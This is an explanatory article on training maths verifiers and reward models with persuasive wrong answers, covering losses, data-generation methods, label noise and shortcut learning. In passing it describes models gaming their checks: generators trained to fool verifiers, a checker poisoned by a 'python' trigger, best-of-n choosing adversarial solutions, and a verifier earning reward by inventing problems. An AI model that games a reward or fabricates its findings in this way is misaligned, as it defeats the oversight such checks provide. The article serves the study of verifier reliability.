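# Training verifiers on persuasive errors and what the verifiers learn from them

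## What is a verifier, and why train it on convincing mistakes?

In machine learning, a verifier is a model that takes a problem and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is right, giving either a yes-or-no verdict or a score. Developers use verifiers to check the work of other models, chiefly large language models, which can write solutions to mathematics and programming problems far faster than anyone can read them. A verifier learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Developers often add persuasive errors to these examples, which are wrong answers that look right to the person or model judging them. They hope that a verifier trained on convincing mistakes will let fewer of them through. Whether it does depends on what the verifier learns from the added examples, which could be something other than how to find a mistake.

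*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced trained verifiers for mathematics. The team, at OpenAI, collected 8,500 grade-school word problems. They briefly trained a language model on these, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict the marks. Given a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that wrote a single solution. OpenAI noted in its account of the work that GPT-3, its language model at the time, could "mimic the cadence of correct solutions" and still make critical errors of logic, so persuasive errors were present from the start without anyone planting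 them.

### Kinds of verifier and what people use them for

Cobbe and colleagues trained an outcome verifier, which predicts whether a solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 solution steps and trained a PRM on the labels. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the step scores, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores only 0.60. When they used each verifier to select a solution from a pool, the PRM's selections were correct more often than an outcome verifier's, and its lead grew with the size of the pool. The two verifiers were trained on different data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions to train both.

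A preference reward model learns from comparisons. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to give that answer the higher score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most common type of reward model. It predicts preference, but it works as a verifier if every pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained their verifier on such pairs, including some from generators they rewarded for fooling the verifier.

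Prompted judges need no special training. The user gives a general-purpose language model instructions, a question and one or more answers, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt that tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, presumably out of concern that these could sway the verdict.

Some recent trained verifiers write an analysis before giving a verdict. This suits mathematical proofs, which may have no final number to compare with an answer key. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained models that end their analysis with a yes or no. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

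People use all of these verifiers in two main ways. The first is best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n answers and the one with the highest score is kept. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a verifier can score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Shao and colleagues did both. Their verifier's score was the reward for a model that learned to write proofs, and on the hardest problems they kept refining a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 checks or they reached the limit on rounds.

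### The two usual losses

A loss is the number that training drives down. For a verifier that answers yes or no, the usual loss is

$$L = -\big[\,r\log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the verifier's probability that the solution is right, and $r$ is 1 if it really is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is close to zero when the verifier is confident and correct, and it climbs steeply when the verifier is confident and mistaken. A PRM applies the same formula at the end of each step. (Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, and found that the choice made a negligible difference.)

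Preference reward models use the Bradley-Terry comparison loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the scores of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a probability. If the right answer scores three points higher, the loss is about 0.05; if the wrong one does, it is about 3.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. This means the scores rank answers, but anyone who wants a verdict of right or wrong has to choose a threshold separately.

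### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

Suppose a shop sells a coat for $80, raises the price by 25 per cent, and later takes 25 per cent off the new price. What does the coat cost now?

- A right solution: a quarter of 80 is 20, so the price rises to $100. A quarter of 100 is 25, so it falls to $75.
- A clumsy wrong solution: 80 + 25 = 115, and 115 − 25 = 90, so the coat costs $90.
- A persuasive wrong solution: the shop first raises the price by 25 per cent and then lowers it by 25 per cent. Since the two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction, they cancel, and the coat again costs $80.

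The clumsy solution treats per cent as dollars and gets an addition wrong, so almost any verifier should reject it. The persuasive one has no arithmetic mistakes, and its only error is the claim that the changes cancel. They don't, because the second 25 per cent applies to a larger sum. Passing this solution would be a false acceptance, and failing the $75 solution would be a false rejection, which many papers call a false positive and a false negative.

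The two rates can differ a good deal within one verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model verifier that passed 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and failed 16.2 per cent of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

### Why ordinary mistakes are not enough

Suppose a verifier is much better than that and rejects 99 per cent of a random batch of wrong answers. It is then used to search for a right answer to a hard problem, where the generator produces 1,000 wrong answers and ten right ones. About ten of the wrong answers pass. If the verifier passes nine out of ten right answers, a random choice among the 19 that pass has a 47 per cent chance of being right. Generating ten times as many answers does not help, because about 100 wrong answers and 90 right ones then pass.

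Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let $p$ now be the chance that a single answer is right, $\tau$ the share of right answers that pass and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass. Choosing at random among the passing answers, out of $N$ in all, succeeds with probability

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the share of passing answers that are right, and it sets a ceiling on accuracy however many answers are sampled. In the example above, a verifier that recognised every right answer would raise the ceiling from 47 per cent to 50. Accepting one in 1,000 wrong answers instead of one in 100 would raise it to 90. For hard problems, then, nearly all the value of a better verifier comes from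 rejecting the rare wrong answers that would otherwise pass.

Judges' mistakes are not independent, so asking more judges does not solve the problem. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in a MATH-500 dataset fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

Picking the single top-scored answer changes the arithmetic, since what matters then is who sits at the very top of the score range. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the best-scored right answer and the best-scored wrong one. Say that both sets of scores follow bell curves, and that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread. More sampling helps at first, because the averages decide small contests. Later it hurts, because the wider curve produces the more extreme scores.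 The wrong side catches up at roughly

$$n^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{d^2}{2e^2}\right)$$

answers, where $d$ is the lead of right answers in average score and $e$ is the excess spread of the wrong ones. With $d = 1.5$ and $e = 0.5$ that is about 90 answers. Trim the excess spread to 0.4 and it is about 1,100. Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the formula gives a rough scale and not an exact peak, but it does suggest why a modest improvement on the most convincing errors could be worth so much.

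Cobbe and colleagues had already found that their results improved up to 400 candidate solutions per problem and then got worse, which they put down to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The generator was trained to solve the problems, not to deceive the verifier, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate favoured wrong solutions that the verifier scored too highly.

People who use a verifier to gather training data have the same problem. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-mark solutions that a verifier had passed. The experts found 28 per cent of the solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 35 per cent when it had needed three or four, and 49 per cent when it had needed five to eight. The problems that took more attempts were also harder, so the figures do not isolate the effect of searching longer. But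 difficulty is part of the mechanism, because when the model produces fewer right solutions, wrong ones make up a larger share of those that pass. Two language-model judges re-marked solutions from the hardest group and found only 24 and 13 per cent of them wrong.

Training a model against a verifier's score exploits the verifier's errors even more, because a model that stumbles on a trick that passes will use it more in the next round. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model in training can find the error and repeat it. In one experiment they summarise, Egashira and colleagues made a checker wrongly pass answers containing the trigger "python". The model trained against it ended with 0.6 per cent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning.

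This is a reason to add persuasive errors to the training data, since random sampling supplies so few. The verifier that passes one wrong answer in 100 would need 100,000 sampled wrong answers, each with a reliable label, to get a thousand examples of what it gets wrong. The other 99,000 teach it very little because, under the yes/no loss, the push an example gives to the verifier's raw score equals the difference between $p$ and $r$. A wrong answer that the verifier already scores at 0.01 gives a push of 0.01, while one that it scores at 0.99 gives a push of 0.99, which is 99 times as large.

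Lightman and colleagues acted on this reasoning by sending their labellers solutions that their current best PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers, they estimated that one label selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 chosen uniformly. The estimate is encouraging, but it comes from the slopes of fitted lines. When they tried to keep retraining the selecting model as data came in, the process became unstable, and they could not work out why.

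The need for this training grows as generators improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that weak generators make surface-level errors that verifiers easily reject, such as contradicting themselves, and that stronger generators make fewer of them. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the same work, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68 per cent to 17 per cent as the generator got stronger. Realistic wrong examples are especially scarce for proofs, since published solutions supply many correct proofs but hardly any convincing flawed ones. Yang and colleagues also observed that verifiers tend to be permissive at the start of training, when they are more likely to accept a flawed proof than to find its decisive error.

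### Four things the verifier might learn

There are good reasons to add persuasive errors to the training data, but their labels usually show only whether a solution is right or wrong, which leaves open what the verifier learns from them. If the data contained thousands of solutions like the $80 coat, all marked wrong, a verifier could learn at least four different things that would help it predict those labels.

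1. Find the flaw. The verifier checks whether a 25 per cent cut really undoes a 25 per cent rise, and rejects the solution because it does not. This is what the developers want.
2. Distrust a style. The persuasive errors read smoothly and sound sure of themselves, so the verifier lowers the score of anything that reads that way, a well-written $75 solution included.
3. Recognise the source of the text. If one model wrote most of the planted errors, its habits of layout and phrasing separate wrong from right with no mathematics at all.
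4. Reject more of everything. Greater suspicion all round catches more of the wrong answers and sacrifices some right ones.

Distrusting a style and recognising a source are shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that fits the training labels by using surface cues, such as fluency, length or format, which can change without affecting correctness. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the first trained verifiers used similar shortcuts. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which they took as a sign that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than a thorough check.

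A verifier that rejects too many answers can look successful if only false acceptances are counted. Gupta and Joshi report that one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted just 2.0 per cent of wrong answers in a test with artificially corrupted solutions, but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. The figures don't show how the model became so strict. Any claim of improvement therefore needs to include a measure of discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones wherever the threshold lies. When the share of wrong answers in training rises, a verifier can reduce the yes/no loss by lowering all its scores, but this doesn't reduce the comparison loss, because lowering both scores in a pair by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. Lightman and colleagues judged that training an outcome verifier only on their selected solutions would be a problem, because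 those solutions leaned heavily towards wrong answers.

Even a verifier that explains itself can reach the right verdict without finding the flaw. Shao and colleagues noticed that theirs could earn full reward on a faulty proof by predicting the correct score while inventing problems. They added a second model to check whether the reported problems were real, and made its assessment part of the reward. The second model's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change.

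## How are persuasive errors made, and who says they are errors?

Whether a verifier learns to find flaws or picks up a shortcut depends partly on how developers made its training examples. They mainly get persuasive errors by selecting them from a model's ordinary output, planting them in correct answers, mining them with an automatic checker, or training a model to produce them. Each method gets its labels from a different source, and each can leave a surface cue in the text that tends to go with the label.

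### Selecting the errors that score highest

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, their dataset of 800,000 step labels, mostly by selection. They began by asking people to label several alternative next steps at each point of a solution, but the alternatives were repetitive and this phase supplied only about 5 per cent of the labels. The rest came from ten rounds of the same routine:

1. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem.
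2. A program compared the final answers with an answer key and kept the solutions that did not match.
3. The best PRM so far ranked these solutions, and the highest-scoring ones went to the labellers.
4. The labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one.
5. The team retrained the PRM on all the labels to date.

Labellers decided where the mistakes were, and the answer key determined only which solutions they saw. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to limit them to one way of solving the problem. The annotators in an earlier project, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), did have a worked solution, and they looked for the first step that was false or that someone would have to undo to reach the right answer.

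One solution in PRM800K shows what the labels look like. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and the product of the numbers from 1 to 20. In the third step, 200,000 is written as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked the first two steps neutral and the third negative. The remaining steps follow correctly from the error to a wrong answer, and they have no labels. The solution's recorded PRM score was only 0.01. The selection rule takes the best-scoring wrong answers available, and on some problems none of them is convincing.

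Selection reduced the share of solutions that ended correctly from 85.1 per cent in the first phase to 13.2 per cent in the ten later rounds. Yet 74.1 per cent of the steps in those later rounds were correct, because most of the steps in a convincing wrong solution are correct. The imbalance therefore matters less for a PRM than for an outcome verifier, which would see nearly seven wrong solutions for every correct one.

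Lightman and colleagues lacked the resources to test the selection rule at full scale. Their 2.6-fold estimate comes from a smaller simulation, which used a mix less heavily weighted towards persuasive wrong answers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of those chosen for training, 80 per cent were the highest-scoring wrong answers, and the other 20 per cent were the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions, right or wrong. The gain seemed to weaken when they chose 200 solutions per problem. They suspected that these lacked variety, since 200 is a fifth of the pool.

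Nearly all the solutions in PRM800K, right and wrong, come from the same model, so a verifier mostly can't separate them by which model wrote them. But the way solutions are selected can create another shortcut. Suppose the current PRM overrates solutions with short, tidy steps. The highest-scoring wrong solutions will then tend to be tidy, and a verifier trained on them could learn to treat tidiness as a sign of error. Step labels weaken this effect, because most steps in a tidy wrong solution are labeled positive. Selecting some right solutions for their high scores would also help, because the tidy solutions would then include right ones as well as wrong ones.

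### Planting a mistake in a right answer

Another approach starts from a correct solution. A person or a model makes one step false and adjusts the later steps so that the solution stays coherent. The $75 solution to the coat problem could become: "A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price rises to $100. A quarter of 80 is 20, so it falls to $80." The discount is now calculated from the original price instead of the raised one. Whoever planted the mistake knows where it is, so the label includes its exact location with no extra work.

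That label can still be wrong. A model that tries to break a step may only replace it with another valid one, and the original solution may have contained an unnoticed mistake. The bigger worry is that planting an error can leave a trace that a verifier can detect without understanding the math. If whoever plants the error changes the second discount to $20 but leaves the final price at $75, a verifier can spot the contradiction without understanding percentages. If a model rewrites the whole ending, only the wrong solutions change author partway through.

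*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models easily detect errors made by simply breaking a solution's logic, although its comparisons did not include planted errors. Whoever plants errors also tends to choose mistakes that occur to them, which may not be the ones models make when trying to answer correctly. This is a concern for critic models trained on bugs planted in code.

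### Mining near-misses with a checker

In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) use a program called MathVerifier to search a model's own solutions for near-misses. The program compares each solution with a worked reference solution and produces six error scores. Three measure how much the steps differ in content from the reference, how many are missing or unnecessary, and how much their order differs. The other three cover contradictions between steps, faulty formulas or arithmetic, and a wrong final answer.

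A weighted sum of all six scores gives a "wrongness" score. An "absurdity" score leaves out the arithmetic and the final answer. The program then selects hard negatives without needing a person to read them. Here, hard negatives are solutions that the model was confident about, that are nearly right, and that have high absurdity or a particular kind of logical or structural error.

A correct solution can also be far from the reference. Someone could solve the coat problem in one line, as 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 75, which would appear to skip steps compared with a reference that works out each price in turn. The three distance scores make up 40 per cent of wrongness and 65 per cent of absurdity. The rule also does not require a wrong final answer, because Lu and colleagues want to catch solutions that reach the right number by invalid reasoning. An unusual but valid solution could therefore enter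 the data as an error, and a verifier trained on enough of these might learn to check whether a solution resembles a textbook solution.

Lu and colleagues also calculate how much each example should count in training:

$$w = \text{wrongness} + (1-c) + \frac{\text{perplexity}}{100}$$

where $c$ reflects the model's confidence in its final answer, and perplexity measures how unlikely the model finds the text as a whole. This sits oddly with the selection rule, which looks for confident solutions, while the weight is larger for unconfident ones. Perplexity typically ran from 5 to 150, so the last term alone can add anything from 0.05 to 1.5 before the weights are rescaled. Strange wording can thus raise an example's weight as much as bad mathematics can.

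### Training a model to be plausibly wrong

Di and colleagues trained a generator to write convincing wrong solutions by reversing the usual reward. First they trained a reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, using the comparison loss with an extra term that keeps the scores centred on zero. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on this reward:

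$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C & \text{if the format is valid and the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c C & \text{if the format is valid and the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \end{cases}$$

$R$ is the reward model's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $C$ is a language-model judge's grade for the reasoning's relevance, consistency with the conclusion, and adherence to the instructions. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each counts. Without the penalty for bad format, the generator could be "wrong" simply by writing an answer that the program cannot read. The answer key alone determines the label, and a solution counts as an error if its final answer doesn't match.

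In an example from Di and colleagues, the reward model gives the generator's wrong solution a score of +3.34, the right solution +3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. They also found more widely that the generator's wrong solutions scored closer to right ones than ordinary wrong solutions did. The Wasserstein distance between the scores of right and wrong solutions, which is roughly how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other, was 1.12 for the generator's solutions and 3.70 for ordinary wrong ones.

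These figures show that the generator learned to satisfy one particular reward model, which is what they had trained it to do. They don't show that its solutions would convince a person or a different verifier. Nor was this reward model hard to fool. On pairs of ordinary right and wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems, it preferred the right one 81 per cent of the time. (Kirchner and colleagues' deceptive generators, which they call sneaky provers, face a verifier that learns from their tricks between rounds.)

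Di and colleagues took their right solutions from the model they wanted to improve and their wrong ones from the generator, so a verifier could predict the label just by recognising which model wrote a solution. The generator's errors also differed from ordinary ones. When another language model sorted them, ordinary wrong solutions mostly had faulty reasoning or false premises, while the generator's mostly had incorrect facts, theorems or definitions inside an otherwise coherent argument. Training a verifier only on the generator's output would therefore give it many examples of misquoted theorems and far fewer of bad inferences.

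Lu and colleagues and Di and colleagues both trained solvers, so it is still unknown what a verifier would learn from either kind of data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to write the rejected one. Di and colleagues' solvers improved slightly, scoring on average 0.24 to 0.55 points higher than models that had already been through reinforcement learning. A solver can improve by copying the preferred answers, so even a large gain would not show that a verifier had learned to find mistakes.

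### Automatic labels for single steps

An answer key can label a whole solution, but training a PRM requires knowing which step went wrong, and human labellers are expensive. The common substitute is Monte Carlo estimation. A model tries to finish the solution several times from each step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer determines the step's label. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used this method on about 500,000 problems, with eight completions per step, but the resulting PRMs were much worse at identifying the wrong step than one trained on PRM800K's human labels.

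A step's label depends on the model that finishes the solution. As *Athena* (2025) explains, a strong model can recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer, while a weak one may fail even after a correct step. A strong model that continued from "the two changes cancel" might recalculate the price and arrive at $75, and the false claim would then be labelled correct. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) compared the labels that two models gave to the steps of 1,000 solutions. The labels matched on only 79 per cent of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. *Athena* keeps only the steps that a weak and a strong model label the same way, which made the labels more accurate in a small check against PRM800K.

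### The most convincing errors may be right answers

All these methods look for examples marked wrong that resemble right answers. Right answers with a wrong label fit that description perfectly.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the answer key wrongly fails 2 per cent of the right ones. About 2 per cent of the answers marked wrong are then actually right. Suppose also that a good verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones. Keeping only the marked-wrong answers that the verifier accepts retains most of the mislabelled right answers and discards nearly all the real errors. About 64 per cent of the resulting "persuasive errors" are right.

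In general, the mislabelled share is

$$\frac{m p \tau}{m p \tau + (1-p) f}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $m$ is the share of right answers that the key fails, and $\tau$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier passes. The formula assumes that the key's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. With a worse verifier that passes 10 per cent of wrong answers, the mislabelled share falls to 15 per cent. Better verifiers therefore need cleaner labels, because they leave fewer real errors to outnumber the mislabelled answers.

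Because the verifier is confident that these answers are right, their wrong labels also have a large influence on training, and enough of them would lead the verifier to reject good work.

Real answer keys and checking programs make such mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xu and colleagues, which found that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 answers rejected by a checker were right. The usual causes were differences in language, formatting or notation. These label errors are worse than random noise because the verifier can learn to associate unusual notation with the label "wrong".

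Gupta and Joshi also report that 16.4 per cent of one model's supposedly wrong answers were right. The figure comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which re-examined a published set of answers marked wrong from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. Zhu and Kang checked 20 at random and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised an equivalent expression.

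To clean the whole set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker to compare the set's answers with the longer list. A GPT-5 judge reviewed the answers that still seemed wrong. They corrected the judge's instructions until a fresh sample of 100 decisions contained no mistakes. They removed 16.4 per cent of the set, including 9.0 per cent because of incomplete answer keys.

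The true mislabelling rate may be a little lower, because an error in GPT-5 Pro's list could only make Zhu and Kang discard an answer that really was wrong. The eight out of 20, however, suggest that the rate may be higher. Whatever the exact rate, Zhu and Kang argue that it was enough to distort earlier research, which had found that training on entirely wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on right ones. With the cleaned set, the model ended up 9 points behind on MATH-500. Nobody had picked these answers for scoring well with a verifier, and the formula suggests that doing so would have raised the mislabelled share.

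The evidence about PRM800K is much weaker. Gupta and Joshi say that about 20 per cent of its labels are wrong, a figure they take from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* mentions it in a single sentence, with a footnote to a comment in the dataset's online repository. The figure is not implausible, since Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75 per cent of a screening test. But they also included further test problems in every round and removed labellers whose work got worse. The 20 per cent figure is better treated as a rumour worth checking than as a measurement. People did at least examine the selected solutions, so a right answer that the program had misgraded could still get positive labels.

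Researchers who train search models ran into the same problem earlier. A search model learns to match questions with passages that answer them, and its hard negatives are highly ranked passages that nobody has marked as relevant. *RocketQA* (2020) examined the top unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70 per cent were relevant. Such mislabelling should be less common in mathematics, where each answer has at least been checked against a key.

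To fix this, they had a slower, more accurate model re-score the passages and kept only those it confidently judged irrelevant. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) lists a case in which removing mislabelled negatives raised a search model's score from 81.9 to 84.1. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) uses language models to relabel such passages instead of discarding them. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes another option, which is to avoid the hardest negatives and sample ones of moderate similarity.

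These remedies have drawbacks for training verifiers. Moderately hard examples are safer but teach the verifier less. A second model that filters the data will remove correct answers mislabelled as errors, but it will also remove any real error that fools it, which may be the most useful kind of example. A check that doesn't depend on how convincing the text is, such as an exact calculation, avoids this problem when such a check is available.

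Training on wrongly labelled answers can make a solver worse. In one test, Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that the generator's answers be wrong, so correct answers could enter the data as rejected examples. A solver trained on this data averaged 27.0 per cent on five mathematics tests, down from 33.3 per cent before the training. When they kept the requirement, the solver averaged 34.5 per cent.

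The table compares the four methods by what a verifier could learn from them besides mathematics.

| Method | Source of the label | Same author for right and wrong examples? | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting natural errors that score highly | An answer key picks the solutions and people label the steps | Yes | Whatever style the selecting verifier overrates |
| Planting a mistake in a right answer | The person or model that planted it | Only in part, if someone else rewrote a passage | A change of style partway through, leftover contradictions, a narrow range of mistakes |
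| Mining near-misses with a checker | The checker, using a reference solution | Yes, if the right examples are also the model's own | Distance from the reference solution, unlikely wording |
| Training a model to be plausibly wrong | A mismatch with the answer key | No, if the right examples come from another model | The generator's habits of phrasing, a surplus of false facts and theorems |

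## Why can the same data teach either lesson, and how can we tell which was learned?

Training rewards a verifier for using any feature of the text that predicts the label, so it can learn to treat smooth prose as a sign of error instead of learning to find the false step. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Most experiments on it use images or artificial data, but they give some reason to expect that a verifier will learn to use the prose before it learns to find errors.

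### Why models learn the easy feature

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. The researchers built artificial datasets with a core feature that indicated the label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was easier to extract. When the two were equally predictive, neural networks favoured the shortcut. If the shortcut was sufficiently easier to extract, the networks favoured it even when it was less predictive, for instance when it was right 85 per cent of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. In a version with pictures, enlarging an object was enough to make an image classifier favour it.

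Fluency is also present in every sentence of a persuasive solution, while the flaw in the $80 coat solution is a single claim that two changes cancel. Language models have also learned a good deal about style before verifier training starts. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that Lovering and colleagues could predict a feature's influence on a language model from how extractable it was after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it.

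Networks also tend to learn easy features first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network trained on handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their labels. The network learns colour quickly, and shape becomes dominant only later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the shortcut faster early in training if the shortcut is strong enough and common enough in the data.

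A network that learns a shortcut early can still learn the core feature later. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on logical functions, where they could set the difficulty of the shortcut and the core feature exactly. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often. But with an unlimited supply of examples they eventually learned it perfectly, even at a correlation setting of 0.99. They also kept the shortcut, in a largely separate set of neurons. With limited data, which is all that verifier developers ever have, the delay made the final model worse.

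The order of training data may matter too. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image models whose early training data had textures that strongly predicted the label often failed when the texture later conflicted with the object. Degrading the image did not help if the texture still predicted the label. Weakening the link between texture and label did help, but later training on shortcut-rich data could quickly undo the benefit. By analogy, a final round of training on persuasive errors could teach a well-trained verifier a new shortcut.

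None of these experiments trained a verifier, but reward models behave similarly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data learn a strong link between length and score, even though the imbalance in the data is mild.

### How persuasive errors can reverse a cue

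Suppose a developer has 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, each either fluent or plain. The table shows an ordinary training set and two ways of changing its wrong answers.

| Training set | Right answers, fluent / plain | Wrong answers, fluent / plain | Share of fluent answers that are right | Share of plain answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 450 / 50 | 100 / 400 | 82% | 11% |
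| Only persuasive errors | 450 / 50 | 500 / 0 | 47% | 100% |
| Errors matched in style | 450 / 50 | 450 / 50 | 50% | 50% |

In the ordinary set, a verifier that accepts fluent answers and rejects plain ones judges 85 per cent of answers correctly without reading any mathematics. Replacing all the wrong answers with persuasive wrong ones removes that shortcut but creates the opposite one, because every plain answer is now right. A verifier that learned to accept plain answers and reject fluent ones would be correct on only 15 per cent of the ordinary set, because it would accept the plain wrong answers and reject most of the right ones.

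The reversed cue is much weaker than the original, however. Under the yes/no loss, a verifier that answers 50 per cent every time has an average loss of 0.693. The best verifier that looks only at style can reduce this to 0.418 on the ordinary set, but only to 0.657 on the persuasive one, where 95 per cent of the answers are fluent. To reduce the loss further, a verifier has to use something other than style, and it might do so by finding flaws or by recognising the writer. The reversed cue is still a danger because every plain answer in the persuasive set is correct, so training on that set never corrects a verifier for accepting all plain answers.

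In the matched set, an answer's style carries no information about whether it is right. The developer can build this set by replacing 350 of the 400 plain wrong answers with fluent ones. Adding fluent errors without removing plain ones is much less efficient. The developer would have to add 3,500 to make 90% of the wrong answers fluent, which would leave only one answer in nine right.

The same thing happens when the verifier compares a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. The following figures assume that the two answers' styles are independent. With ordinary errors, the right answer is the only fluent one in 72 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.8) and the wrong answer is the only fluent one in 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2). With only persuasive errors, the right answer is the only plain one in 10 per cent of pairs, and both are fluent in the other 90 per cent. If wrong answers are fluent as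 often as right ones, each is the only fluent one in 9 per cent of pairs, so fluency no longer indicates which answer is right.

### What each loss can teach

The comparison loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so it can teach a verifier to distrust fluent answers but not to be more suspicious of everything. Distrusting fluency changes the gap between a fluent answer and a plain one, while adding a constant to both scores doesn't. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same problem, the constant can differ between problems without affecting the loss. A score of 2 could therefore be high for one problem and low for another, which makes any single threshold for accepting answers unreliable.

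Kirchner and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the loss that penalises large squared scores. Adding a constant to every score for a problem changes the penalty, which is smallest when the scores average zero. They trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so zero should fall somewhere between the two groups and can serve as a threshold, but its position depends on the mix of solutions. In their preliminary experiments, training went much the same way overall with the comparison loss as with the yes/no loss, and they chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience.

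The yes/no loss sets a general level of suspicion. If the same constant is added to every raw score, the loss is lowest when that constant makes the average predicted probability equal the share of right answers in the data.

The developer who added 3,500 fluent errors would see this effect. Suppose an answer's content makes it 80 per cent likely to be right (odds of 4 to 1) when right and wrong answers are equally common. With eight wrong answers for every right one, the odds fall to 4 to 8, and the verifier should report 33 per cent, which is correct for the training mix. But a user who keeps the threshold at 50 per cent will now reject the answer, even though the verifier has learned nothing new about mathematics. The user could undo the shift by multiplying the odds by eight or by choosing a new threshold.

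### Catching more errors or telling them apart

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has separate measures for the ability to discriminate and the readiness to respond. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects and $F$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

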